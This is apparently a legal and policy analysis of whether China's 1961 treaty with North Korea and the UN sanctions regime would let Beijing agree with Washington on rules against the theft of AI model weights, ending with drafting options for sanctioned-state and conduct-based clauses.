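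Under Article II, if any state makes an armed attack on one party and so involves it in a state of war, the other must "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal". Copying a model or promising to prevent copying would not trigger this duty, but a military response to a theft could. If the United States bombed a building where a stolen model was running, North Korea could ask China for military help. Deleting the copy by hacking would be much less likely to count as an armed attack. Chinese negotiators would not want an AI agreement to include anything that could be read as permission to use force.

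Article III bars each party from joining an alliance or bloc against the other, or taking part in "any action or measure directed against" it. Anyone who argues that Beijing cannot sign has to rely mainly on the quoted phrase.

Article IV commits the parties to keep consulting on "all important international questions of common interest". This entitles North Korea to hear about an AI agreement, but not to veto it. Neither government has treated the duty as demanding. In July 1992 the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, flew to North Korea to tell Kim Il Sung that China was about to recognise South Korea, which it did the next month. In 2006 North Korea reportedly gave China about twenty minutes' notice of its first nuclear test.

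Article V calls for China and North Korea to give each other whatever economic and technical aid is "possible" and to cooperate on science and technology. A promise never to pass model weights to North Korea would conflict with this article more than with Article III. But China can judge for itself what is possible, and a rule limited to theft would still let China share its own technology.

Under Article VII, the treaty stays in force until both parties agree to amend or end it. Hiru News' *What is the China-North Korea Treaty?* (2026), which reprints a BBC text, dates the last renewal to 2021, but the treaty has no expiry date and does not need renewing, so its anniversaries are political occasions. The Soviet Union's treaty with North Korea, signed five days earlier, had a fixed term, and Russia let it lapse in 1996. China cannot do that, and it has no right to leave by giving notice.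 If the treaty did forbid an AI agreement, Beijing would need North Korea's consent to amend or end it.

### How much of an alliance is left

Chinese officials describe the treaty warmly. In Xinhua's *Xi, Kim exchange congratulations over 65th anniversary of China-DPRK Treaty of Friendship* (2026), Xi credits it with laying "an important political and legal foundation" for the friendship. The Korea Times' *China celebrates 65th anniversary of treaty with N. Korea* (2026) reports that North Korean Premier Pak Thae-song and Cai Qi, one of the Chinese Communist Party's most senior officials, attended a ceremony in Beijing the day before the anniversary.

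Chinese scholars quoted in state media express the same view. In Global Times' *Xi holds talks with DPRK top leader* (2026), Yang Xiyu of the China Institute of International Studies calls the friendship a constructive force for peace on the Korean Peninsula. Da Zhigang of the Heilongjiang Academy of Social Sciences expects more regular cooperation on trade and local exchanges. Neither discusses what China would do in a war. Their agreement is weak evidence, because state media would be unlikely to print serious doubts about the alliance in the week of a state visit.

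Chinese scholars and officials have been much cooler toward North Korea when relations were bad. In 2013 a foreign ministry spokesperson described the relationship as one between normal states. In 2017 the historian Shen Zhihua, a leading Chinese expert on the Korean War, said in a lecture that North Korea was China's "latent enemy". That August the Global Times argued in an editorial that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first at American territory and the United States retaliated, but should intervene if Washington and Seoul tried to overthrow the North Korean government. This position fits Article II quite well, since the promise there covers a party that is attacked.

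The treaty also has little military machinery behind it. Chinese troops left North Korea in 1958, and the two armies have no joint command like that of the United States and South Korea. In June 2026 Xi proposed more exchanges in "law enforcement, military affairs and others", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Holds Talks with Kim Jong Un* (2026). North Korea's account left out the military part, as Rachel Minyoung Lee points out in *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang* (Town et al.), a collection of comments from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Another contributor, J. James Kim, judges that the two countries are getting closer but are not fully aligned.

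The alliance had a very good year politically in 2026. Xi went to Pyongyang in June for the first time in seven years. Kim Jong Un crossed a new bridge to the Chinese city of Dandong in October, then came to Beijing on 1 December for the first state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982. North Korea's party newspaper called 2026 the most significant year in the history of the relationship, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says China summit concludes most significant year in bilateral ties* (2026), a Reuters report. According to the same report, North Korea's turn towards Russia, including a defence treaty signed in 2024, had shaken the relationship, and China is uneasy about new talks between Kim and Trump.

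At the December meeting, Xi said the two sides should safeguard their "respective strategic interests", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). Hong Min, a South Korean analyst quoted in *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen* (Bahk, 2026), reads "respective" as an understanding that neither side will interfere with the other's interests, so that Pyongyang can deal with Moscow and Beijing can deal with Washington. Such an understanding would make it easier for Beijing to sign an AI agreement with Washington. But one adjective is weak evidence, and Xi also spoke of "common interests" in the same talks. The Chinese account of the June meeting had also already used "respective".

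### Whether Beijing still calls for denuclearisation

China's treatment of North Korea's nuclear weapons is the best available guide to how it would respond if North Korea had a dangerous AI model. For years Chinese officials routinely said they wanted a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons. They have largely stopped saying so, without announcing a change of policy.

China's account of Kim Jong Un's visit to Beijing in September 2025 did not mention denuclearisation. Neither did a government white paper on arms control that November, although earlier Chinese papers had called for it. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun, when asked to confirm this, replied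 only that China's position had "continuity and consistency". China's accounts of the June and December meetings with Kim Jong Un do not mention denuclearisation.

A journalist from the French news agency AFP tried again on 2 December. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 2, 2026* (2026), Mao declined to say whether the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons. When asked to clarify China's position on other countries having them, she said it "remains unchanged" but did not say what it was.

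Scholars outside China mostly conclude that Beijing has given up on denuclearising North Korea. Minseon Ku of DePaul University thinks Beijing has probably accepted North Korea as a nuclear state, and Seong-Hyon Lee of Harvard sees a shift towards keeping the North Korean government in place, according to Daily Sabah's *Xi touts 'new heights' in China-N. Korea ties during Pyongyang trip* (2026). They may well be right about what Beijing expects. But a South Korean presidential official said in December that China had never used language recognising North Korea as a nuclear weapons state. Using such language would be a much bigger step than ceasing to mention denuclearisation.

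When The Korea Times asked the Chinese embassy in Seoul whether China now accepted North Korea as a de facto nuclear power, the embassy pointed to Ambassador Dai Bing's remarks of 26 November, in which he said that the authority of the Non-Proliferation Treaty "must be upheld" (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*). The treaty allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, and North Korea isn't one of them, so citing this general rule implies a criticism of North Korea that no Chinese official had to state. A rule on model weights could let Beijing criticize North Korea in the same indirect way.

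### The legal argument against signing

A lawyer for North Korea could argue that China cannot sign an agreement that treats North Korean hackers as thieves and obliges China to help stop them. The lawyer would say that Article III forbids China to take part in any measure directed against North Korea, that such an agreement is one, and that China cannot leave the treaty on its own.

The weak point is the phrase "directed against", which ordinarily means "aimed at". A law against burglary is not directed against one family, even if the police suspect that family of recent break-ins. The rest of Article III supports this reading because it mentions alliances and blocs of the kind that governments form against an opponent. A rule against weight theft would be useful even if North Korea did not exist, since criminals, dishonest employees and other intelligence services could also steal a model.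 The part of the rule that requires developers to guard their own files is hardly an action against anyone.

North Korea could still argue that a generally worded agreement is a measure aimed at it, because "measure" is a broad word and governments sometimes write general rules with one target in mind. Its best evidence would be a statement by American officials that the agreement was meant for North Korea, or a definition with details that fit only North Korea. Washington would therefore make it easier for China to sign by not saying publicly that North Korea is its concern.

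China's behaviour suggests that it reads Article III narrowly. It voted for every Security Council resolution that imposed sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, though as a permanent member it could have vetoed any of them. Those resolutions name North Korea throughout and are plainly directed against it. Either Beijing thought that the treaty allowed these votes, or it decided that breaking the treaty was worth it.

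North Korea disagreed. Its state news agency accused China in 2017 of dancing to America's tune, and later of crossing a "red line" in the relationship. So the votes are evidence only of how China understands the treaty. But North Korea did not claim the treaty had ended, and both governments celebrated it this year.

China's other defence is Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Article 25 requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a binding decision also takes priority. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 1992, when Libya refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya relied on a treaty that let it try suspects at home. The court declined to protect that right for the time being,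 because the Council had ordered Libya to surrender the men and its order appeared to override the treaty.

The same applies to the 1961 treaty. In Article V, for example, China promised North Korea technical cooperation, but the UN Security Council restricted such cooperation in 2016, and China must follow the Council's resolutions where they conflict with the treaty.

Article 103 excuses a state for obeying a Security Council decision, but it doesn't explain China's vote to adopt one, because the Charter didn't require China to vote yes. It also doesn't give priority to an ordinary agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would rank equally with the 1961 treaty. China would owe the two sets of promises to different partners, and if they conflicted, it would have to break one. China could use Article 103 only if the Council had already imposed the duty in question or adopted the AI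 rule itself, which Russia could veto.

The legal argument fails mainly because a general rule against theft is not directed against North Korea. Article 103 of the UN Charter is a useful backup argument for duties that the Security Council has already imposed.

### Naming, covering and enforcing

Naming North Korea in the text would be the hardest term for Beijing to accept, because it would publicly accuse an ally in a document negotiated with that ally's main enemy. China did accept this in the sanctions resolutions, but those came just after nuclear or long-range missile tests, most of which North Korea had announced itself, whereas hackers deny their attacks. On 2 November 2026, a reporter asked about the FBI's statement that North Korea had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on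 November 2, 2026* (2026) gives Mao's whole answer as "We are not familiar with that."

China's response to the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* shows how it prefers to handle a disputed act. China agreed to a Security Council statement that condemned the attack, which it could do because the text did not require it to condemn its ally, North Korea. The statement noted that a South Korean-led investigation blamed North Korea and that North Korea denied it, but did not decide who was responsible.

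China can accept a general rule that covers North Korea much more easily than one that names it. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it promised not to give nuclear weapons to any other country, including North Korea, and the alliance survived. China's 2015 promise to Obama about malicious hacking from Chinese territory made no exception for allies either. Chinese officials can tell Pyongyang that a general rule is about criminals, or about the Americans, without conceding that North Korea steals anything. Washington would lose little by agreeing, because a well-drafted general rule creates the same duties as one that names North Korea. The main benefit of naming North Korea is that nobody can later dispute whether the rule applies to it.

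China would again risk its relations with North Korea when it had to enforce the rule. If an American developer traced a theft to a rented office in Shenyang, Chinese police would have to search the office, seize the computers, question North Koreans who may be military officers, and perhaps send the evidence to the FBI. China's criminal code already prohibits breaking into computer systems and taking data, but the police would still need permission from officials who had considered Kim Jong Un's reaction.

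China has sometimes acted against businesses linked to North Korea, usually on its own terms. In September 2016 police in Liaoning province announced an investigation of Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese company that traded with North Korea. The United States charged the company that same month with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank, and Beijing objected to American "long-arm jurisdiction" over Chinese firms. In January 2018 the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang closed after China ordered North Korean businesses in the country to shut. Defectors had long described the hotel as a base for North Korean hackers, but China issued the order to carry out UN sanctions and did not mention hacking in it.

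Other cases are less encouraging. In 2006, right after voting for the first sanctions, China's UN ambassador said his country did not approve of inspecting cargo to and from North Korea. In March 2020 the United States charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. China is not publicly known to have tried either man.

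An agreement could make enforcement easier for China by letting it act quietly. It might require each government to shut down any theft operation on its territory and return or destroy the copied weights, without having to announce who was behind the theft. But Washington would have trouble telling quiet enforcement from none. Law enforcement cooperation between China and North Korea, which Xi proposed in June, would give Chinese police a discreet channel either for telling the North Koreans to stop or for warning them that the Americans had found their office.

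### Protector or worried neighbour

On one reading, China would keep protecting North Korea after an AI model theft. China accounted for 98 percent of North Korea's official trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026), an Associated Press report. Xi has repeated all year that his firm support for Kim Jong Un's leadership "will remain unchanged". Beijing wants a stable neighbour that keeps American troops away from its border, and theft helps pay for that stability. Some Chinese officials might also see an advantage in an American company losing its most valuable model, especially if a copy could reach China.

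On the other reading, China has its own reasons to fear a North Korea with a powerful stolen model. The WannaCry program of May 2017, which Washington and London blamed on North Korea, spread by itself between computers and locked people's files. It reached nearly 30,000 institutions in China, including universities and petrol stations, according to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. A model that finds software weaknesses could help produce a more harmful program, and the program's makers might again be unable to control where it spread.

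China could also get the blame, since North Korean hackers have often worked from Chinese cities. When North Korea frightens its neighbours, they draw closer to Washington. Michael Cunningham, writing alongside Town, says Beijing is especially concerned that closer ties between Russia and North Korea have strengthened defence coordination among the United States, Japan and South Korea.

Successful theft also weakens China's influence over North Korea. Trade between the two countries came to roughly $2.2 billion in 2024. The Binance theft brought in well over twice that before laundering costs, and a government with that much income has less need to listen to Beijing. CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) reports analysts' view that closer ties do not necessarily bring more leverage.

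Both readings are partly true, and both are compatible with China signing a general rule, but they differ over what it would do afterwards. The nuclear record suggests that fear alone would not be enough to make China enforce the rule. China disliked North Korea's bomb for many of the same reasons and voted for sanctions, but still kept North Korea's economy alive. It enforced the sanctions most clearly between 2016 and 2018, when North Korea was testing weapons every few months and Xi had not yet met Kim Jong Un. With the two leaders now exchanging state visits, Chinese police would probably act against a North Korean theft operation only if it had harmed China, or if ignoring it threatened something Beijing wanted from Washington.

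## Clauses that cover states under UN sanctions

A sanctioned-state clause covers states that are under Chapter VII measures imposed by the UN Security Council, so it can cover North Korea without naming it. China could not accept an agreement that relied on US lists of hostile governments, because the United States can change those lists on its own. It has much less reason to object to Security Council decisions, because China and the United States both voted for every sanctions resolution on North Korea and either can veto a new decision.

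A clause covering states under UN sanctions is probably the easiest for Beijing to sign of those that cover North Korea by its status. But the existing resolutions are mainly about supplying North Korea, and theft doesn't require a willing supplier, so the clause has to add its own duty to prevent theft.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The closest precedent is in the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international trade in conventional weapons, from warships to rifles. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, according to the UN's treaty status record. *Article 6* (2021), a Cambridge University Press chapter, quotes the relevant rule, Article 6(1). It bars a party from authorising a transfer that would violate the party's obligations under UN Security Council measures adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, "in particular arms embargoes". The rule names no country. It bars parties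 from licensing rifle exports to North Korea because the Council has placed the country under an arms embargo. If the Council lifted the embargo, this bar would end without any change to the treaty.

Control Arms, a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, turns the rule into a short procedure in its *Indicator checklist for compliance with ATT Arts 6 & 7* (2026). An official reviews the Council's Chapter VII resolutions and refuses the transfer if a binding measure applies. The official also checks for exemptions and for the risk that the weapons will be diverted to someone other than the stated buyer.

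Copying Article 6(1) for AI models would achieve very little, because it forbids only what the Council has already forbidden. That is enough for rifles, since the Council has banned all arms sales to North Korea, but none of its resolutions on the country mentions model weights. Article 6(1) also limits only what a government may authorise, and no government authorises the theft of a model from one of its own companies. A useful clause would use the Council's decisions only to identify the state and would contain a separate rule about weights.

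The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that it did not intend to join. China abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020. American opponents of the treaty mostly worried about gun rights, so the US decision is poor evidence of how the United States would react to a reference to Chapter VII in an AI agreement.

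The clause below is an illustration that no government has proposed.

> **Illustrative sanctioned-state clause.** Each Party shall prevent the transfer of an AI model's unpublished weights to a sanctioned State, and shall take effective measures to prevent such a State from copying or acquiring them without the permission of the developer that holds them. A "sanctioned State" is a State that the Security Council has ordered, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, to abandon its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, while that order remains in force. The term includes any person or entity acting on that State's behalf or at its direction.

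The last sentence is based on the Council's sanctions on North Korean organisations, which extend to people acting "on their behalf or at their direction". It would cover a foreign broker hired by the Reconnaissance General Bureau to obtain a model, and an IT worker stealing for the government, even one employed by a trading company.

### What the North Korea resolutions already forbid

If the UN Security Council had already barred North Korea from obtaining model weights, the two governments could simply promise to carry out its resolutions. The Council first imposed sanctions in resolution 1718, after the nuclear test of October 2006. It widened them in March 2016 with resolution 2270, adopted with 15 votes in favour and none against (voting record, *Security Council resolution 2270 (2016)*). It went further in *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, *Resolution 2375 (2017)* and *Resolution 2397 (2017)*.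 Seven paragraphs in these resolutions could be relevant to a model.

| Provision | What every UN member must do | Who decides how far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1718, paragraph 8(a)(ii) | Prevent the supply of listed technology for weapons of mass destruction | The Council or its sanctions committee |
| Resolution 1718, paragraph 8(d) | Freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, and keep economic resources from them | The Council or its sanctions committee |
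| Resolution 2270, paragraph 8 | Prevent the supply of any item, except food or medicine, that could directly help North Korea's armed forces develop their capabilities | Each state |
| Resolution 2270, paragraph 27 | Prevent the supply of any item that could contribute to banned weapons programmes or to evading sanctions | Each state |
| Resolution 2321, paragraph 11 | Suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent North Korea or have its official sponsorship | The committee for nuclear, aerospace and advanced manufacturing work, each state for other fields |
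| Resolution 2375, paragraph 18 | Prohibit joint ventures with North Korean partners | The committee |
| Resolution 2397, paragraph 7 | Prohibit the supply of machinery and electrical equipment | The Council, through customs codes |

The lists under resolution 1718 were originally based on those of the international export-control groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. The nuclear group defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. A general-purpose model that can answer questions about centrifuges probably doesn't meet that definition, although a model trained specifically to design them might. The sanctions committee could remove the doubt by adding certain model weights to the lists, but it works by consensus, so any of the Council's fifteen members could block the change.

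The two catch-all paragraphs of resolution 2270 are more promising because they don't depend on a list. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses would directly help North Korea's military hackers. Both paragraphs cover an "item", and the better reading is that model weights can be one, because the Council often uses "items" as shorthand for everything it has banned. In paragraph 7 of resolution 2321, for example, it ordered a list of dual-use "items", and lists of that kind normally include software and technology. A lawyer could still argue that the Council left technology out of the catch-all on purpose, since resolution 1718 speaks of "items, materials, equipment, goods and technology".

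That reading does not settle much, because each state decides whether an item would help North Korea's military. The United States could decide that a frontier model would help and China that it would not, without either clearly being in breach.

The suspension of scientific cooperation has a similar gap. A Chinese laboratory that gave North Korean government researchers a model as part of a joint project would be cooperating with them. But the project would need the committee's approval only if it concerned one of three fields, and AI is not one of them. Otherwise, China may allow the work if it itself determines that the project won't contribute to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the committee in advance. The committee can complain but has no power under this paragraph to block the work.

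The joint-venture ban is much stricter. It applies to North Korean partners whether or not they act for the government, and it required states to close existing ventures within 120 days unless the committee approved them. It exempts certain hydroelectric projects with China and a Russian port and rail project. An AI company with Chinese and North Korean owners would need the committee's approval, even if it never handled a secret model.

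The Council has gone furthest in restricting hardware. Paragraph 7 of resolution 2397 covers customs chapters 84 and 85, which include computers, chips and portable drives. Governments generally apply it to both chapters in full, although someone might argue that an office computer isn't "industrial machinery", the paragraph's term for the goods. Chinese customs officers should therefore stop a truck carrying a server to Pyongyang, or a parcel containing a drive with stolen weights. If someone sent the same weights over the internet, the officers would have to rely on the vaguer rules about technology and items.

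Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375* described these sanctions as an attempt to cut North Korea off from nearly all trade and investment. Despite their breadth, the sanctions leave some doubt about whether they cover AI model weights, because the Council wrote them for trade in coal, fuel, machines and labour, when few diplomats had heard of model weights.

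### Supplying a model and failing to stop a thief

If the resolutions cover weights, a government must prevent their "supply, sale or transfer" to North Korea from its territory or by its nationals, but it is unclear what the government must do when North Korea steals them.

One could argue that stealing weights is also a transfer. Resolution 1718 requires states to "prevent" transfers, a stronger word than "prohibit", and covers indirect transfers through a state's territory. If thieves copied an American model to a rented server in Shenyang and then sent it on to Pyongyang, the transfer would pass through China, which would have a duty to try to stop it.

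The argument is much weaker for the original break-in. In ordinary language, a burglary victim has not transferred anything to the burglar. After North Korean hackers robbed Bangladesh's central bank, the UN experts who monitored the sanctions treated such thefts as sanctions evasion by North Korea and did not accuse Bangladesh of illegally supplying the money. On the same reasoning, the United States would not breach the resolutions if a careless American developer lost a model to hackers. The resolutions also do not require any government to set security standards for AI companies.

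The asset freeze may be the most useful part of the resolutions after a theft. The Council put the Reconnaissance General Bureau on its sanctions list in March 2016. States must keep "economic resources" from the bureau and from people acting for it, and resolution 2270 defines that term to include intangible assets that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. A stolen frontier model fits this definition well, so China would have to prevent a Chinese citizen from selling one to the bureau. If the bureau kept a copy on a server in Dandong, China would arguably have to freeze it, which would mean at least stopping anyone from using or moving it.

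The wording favours reading the freeze broadly enough to cover a model file. North Korea could answer that the Council meant bank accounts and ships, and that officials can't freeze a file that has copies elsewhere. Even on the broader reading, the freeze helps only if somebody can show that the bureau controls the copy or is about to get it. A developer needs protection before then, so the specimen clause adds a separate duty to prevent copying.

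### How China puts the resolutions into its own rules

China carries out the North Korea sanctions mainly through announcements by its Ministry of Commerce, often issued jointly with the customs administration. In September 2013 the ministry and other agencies published a list, more than 200 pages long, of dual-use goods and technologies banned from export to North Korea. They added lists in 2016, 2017 and 2018 as the UN Security Council widened its own. In September 2017 the ministry told Chinese companies to close their joint ventures with North Koreans by the Council's deadline, and in January 2018 it banned machinery exports to North Korea.

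China also has a general export control law, in force since December 2020, that covers technology and technical data as well as goods. The government can ban exports of a controlled item to a particular country. Exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it could endanger national security or be used in weapons of mass destruction. These powers would let the government restrict the transfer of unpublished model weights to North Korea without passing a new law.

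Beijing would struggle to argue that software is too intangible to regulate. In August 2020, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok, China added some AI technologies, including the kind that recommends content to users, to its list of restricted exports. The change gave the government a say over whether ByteDance could sell the app's algorithm to an American buyer.

Like American export rules, these measures do little to stop hackers. China would therefore have to use its police, internet regulators and computer security rules to carry out the part of the specimen clause that covers theft.

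China's record on North Korean workers is also a warning about how it might apply such a clause. Paragraph 8 of resolution 2397 required states to send home nearly all North Koreans earning income on their territory by December 2019. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), estimates that between 20,000 and 70,000 were still working in China. About 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The MSMT is a group of eleven governments that includes the United States but not China. The range of the estimate is very wide, but even the lowest figure is far more than the resolution allows. Most of these workers are ordinary labourers, but their large numbers make it easier for IT workers and hackers to live in China unnoticed.

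### Countries under sanctions because of civil wars

A clause that defines a sanctioned state as "any State under Chapter VII measures" would, read literally, cover every UN member, because resolution 1540 is a Chapter VII measure that binds all of them. Even if everyone understood the phrase to mean sanctions, it would include countries that have nothing to do with AI theft.

The Council often uses arms embargoes to limit civil wars, as it did in South Sudan in 2018. In the Central African Republic, it lifted the embargo on the government in 2024 but kept it for armed groups, and in Yemen its embargo targets the Houthi movement. Under the loose definition, a hospital in Bangui might be unable to license a medical model because the Council had banned weapons for rebels outside the city. African governments would resent being classed with North Korea, and China, which presents itself as their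 partner, would be unlikely to agree.

The specimen clause avoids this because its test is whether the Council has ordered the state to abandon weapons of mass destruction. North Korea meets that test. In paragraph 2 of resolution 2375, the Council repeated, under Chapter VII, that the country must abandon all its nuclear weapons in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner".

Small changes to the wording would bring in other countries. For example, a clause about states that the Council had "called on" to disarm would include Pakistan and India, although neither was under a Chapter VII order. Syria is a closer case, but the specimen clause leaves it out too. In 2013 the Council decided that Syria must not keep chemical weapons, but it did not act under Chapter VII and only threatened to do so if Syria disobeyed.

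### Iran after September 2025

The United States and China disagree about whether Iran is under UN nuclear sanctions. The disagreement comes from an unusual procedure in resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted in 2015 to endorse a nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. The resolution ended the earlier sanctions but allowed them to return 30 days after a party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to comply. Only a new resolution could stop this "snapback", and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution. Russia and China voted for this procedure even though they could not use their own vetoes to block the return of sanctions.

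Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). A resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, and the 30 days ran out at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The main objection to the procedure, CGTN reports, is that the three countries had skipped a 35-day process for settling disputes under the deal. China also argues that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council this September that it had therefore "ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue", according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). China had already set out this position in a joint letter with Iran and Russia to the Council's president (China, Iran and Russia, 2025).

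The Western view is that the sanctions had returned before October, so only the parts of resolution 2231 that suspended them expired. Security Council Report (2025), an independent research organisation in New York, describes both positions. Britain told the Council in 2026 that six older resolutions were in force again, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*.

The Western reading seems to fit the text of resolution 2231 somewhat better, because the resolution let a single party start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed was serious non-compliance. The objection about the skipped procedure still has some merit, and no court is likely to rule on it. Council members disagree even about discussing the subject. According to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*, they had to vote in June 2026 on whether to hold a meeting about it, and China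 and Russia voted no.

A clause covering "States under UN nuclear sanctions" would bring this dispute into the agreement. If Iranian hackers stole a model, the United States would ask China for help under the agreement and China would reply that Iran was not a sanctioned state, with both reading the clause in good faith.

The specimen clause does not cover Iran, whether or not the sanctions are in force, because the Council's old resolutions ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and related work but did not order it to abandon weapons. American officials might dislike this, because Iran also has capable hackers, but a disputed definition would probably not have brought them any Chinese help with Iran.

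The drawback of this precise wording is that North Korea is now the only state that fits it. North Korea could therefore argue that the clause is aimed at it and so breaches its 1961 treaty with China. China could reply that the clause only repeats an order China voted for in 2006.

### If the Council lifts sanctions on North Korea

The Security Council has said it may strengthen, change, suspend or lift its measures depending on what North Korea does. The sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Therefore, neither China nor the United States can act alone to remove North Korea from the clause.

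Partial sanctions relief would not necessarily stop the specimen clause from applying. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017 ended. Trump refused. If he had accepted, North Korea could have sold coal and textiles again, but the order to abandon its nuclear weapons would have remained. The clause depends on that order, so it would have continued to apply.

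A different deal could make the clause lapse. Trump might accept a limit on North Korea's arsenal, and the Council might then replace the order to disarm with an order to stop building more warheads. North Korea would cease to be a sanctioned state that day, even if its Reconnaissance General Bureau was breaking into an American laboratory. This would be a strange result for AI security, since the deal would have addressed only nuclear weapons.

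Drafters could keep the clause in force for North Korea for a set period, such as five years, after the Security Council withdrew its order. But Beijing would have to restrict an ally that the UN no longer restricted, and would lose its best reason for accepting the clause. Alternatively, drafters could let the clause end only if both parties agreed, which would give Washington a veto over North Korea's status.

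If negotiators copied the Iran deal and suspended the order with a snapback procedure, lawyers could argue over whether a suspended order "remains in force". The agreement should answer that question in advance. Otherwise, the two governments could end up repeating the argument about Iran.

### A Council that can no longer add to its sanctions

The UN Security Council is no longer unanimous on North Korea sanctions, as it was from 2006 to 2017. In May 2022, after a series of North Korean missile launches, the United States proposed tighter limits on North Korea's oil imports and an asset freeze on the Lazarus Group, the country's best-known hacking organisation. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution. This was the Council's first public split on North Korea sanctions since 2006.

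The Council's deadlock is a smaller problem for a clause that uses the Council only to identify North Korea. The old orders stay in force until the Council changes them, which deadlock makes unlikely. The Lazarus veto also had limited legal effect, because the freeze on the Reconnaissance General Bureau already extends to organisations the bureau controls. The sanctions committee still does routine work. On 13 November 2026 it updated one entry on its list, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

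The deadlock would do more harm to a clause that depended on new Security Council decisions. Russia or China could block the Council from adding model weights to a list of banned technology. It would also be hard to extend the clause to another country, because the Council would first have to order that country to disarm.

The bigger loss is an agreed source of facts. A UN panel of eight experts, including one from China and one from Russia, used to investigate violations of the North Korea sanctions. Unlike the sanctions, the panel needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto could end it. Russia cast that veto in March 2024, and China abstained. The two countries have since blocked similar work on Iran. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Newsday, describes how they vetoed an extension in September for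 a panel whose members the Council had never approved. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China wanted to stifle reporting on their own dealings with "rogue regimes". Russia, which regards the sanctions on Iran as illegal, replied that the panel had no legal basis.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which operates outside the UN, took over some of the work of the UN's North Korea panel in October 2024. Its members can share intelligence, publish without Chinese or Russian approval and put questions to governments. Before publishing its report on overseas labour, it notified 35 countries and offered to include substantive replies. A report on a stolen AI model could identify the hackers' employer, the companies that hosted their servers and the people who paid them.

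Its findings also lead to some action. In late October, eleven countries and the European Union endorsed its work and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports. But those sanctions are national measures and don't bind China.

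The team has no UN mandate, no right to enter a Chinese data centre and no authority to decide that a state has broken a resolution. Its eleven members are the United States and its allies, which gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss an unwelcome report. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea called the team an American-backed "ghost group" in September. The old panel's reports were often slow and its members argued over the wording, but it was harder for China to reject a finding that a Chinese expert had accepted.

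Enforcement seems to have weakened without the UN panel. Two research groups found that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered through shipping networks in China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the panel may not be the main cause, since both countries also had political reasons to buy the coal. But a stolen model would be harder to track than coal, which travels on ships that satellites can photograph. If China and the United States used the Council's decisions to define who was covered, they would still need their own way to exchange evidence about a theft.

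## Clauses that define the forbidden act

A conduct-based definition names a forbidden act and applies to whoever commits it. Such a rule would treat a North Korean officer who copied model weights without permission the same as a criminal or a dishonest employee, and nobody would first have to decide what kind of state North Korea is. Governments already write rules this way for crimes at sea and computer crime. The difficulty is that the rule would also cover American and Chinese intelligence officers who copied models from laboratories in each other's countries.

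### The acts a rule could cover

A theft usually involves several acts, often by different people in different countries, so a rule that covers only some of those acts can be evaded.

| Act | Who might do it | What happens if the rule omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | An officer of the Reconnaissance General Bureau who enters a developer's network | Police have no case until the officer copies something |
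| Copying | An IT worker with a valid password | Insiders escape because they never had to break in |
| Receiving | A North Korean trading company that buys from a criminal | Pyongyang can buy what it may not steal |
| Running | A hacking unit with a copy on its own server | The holder can use the model freely once the theft is over |
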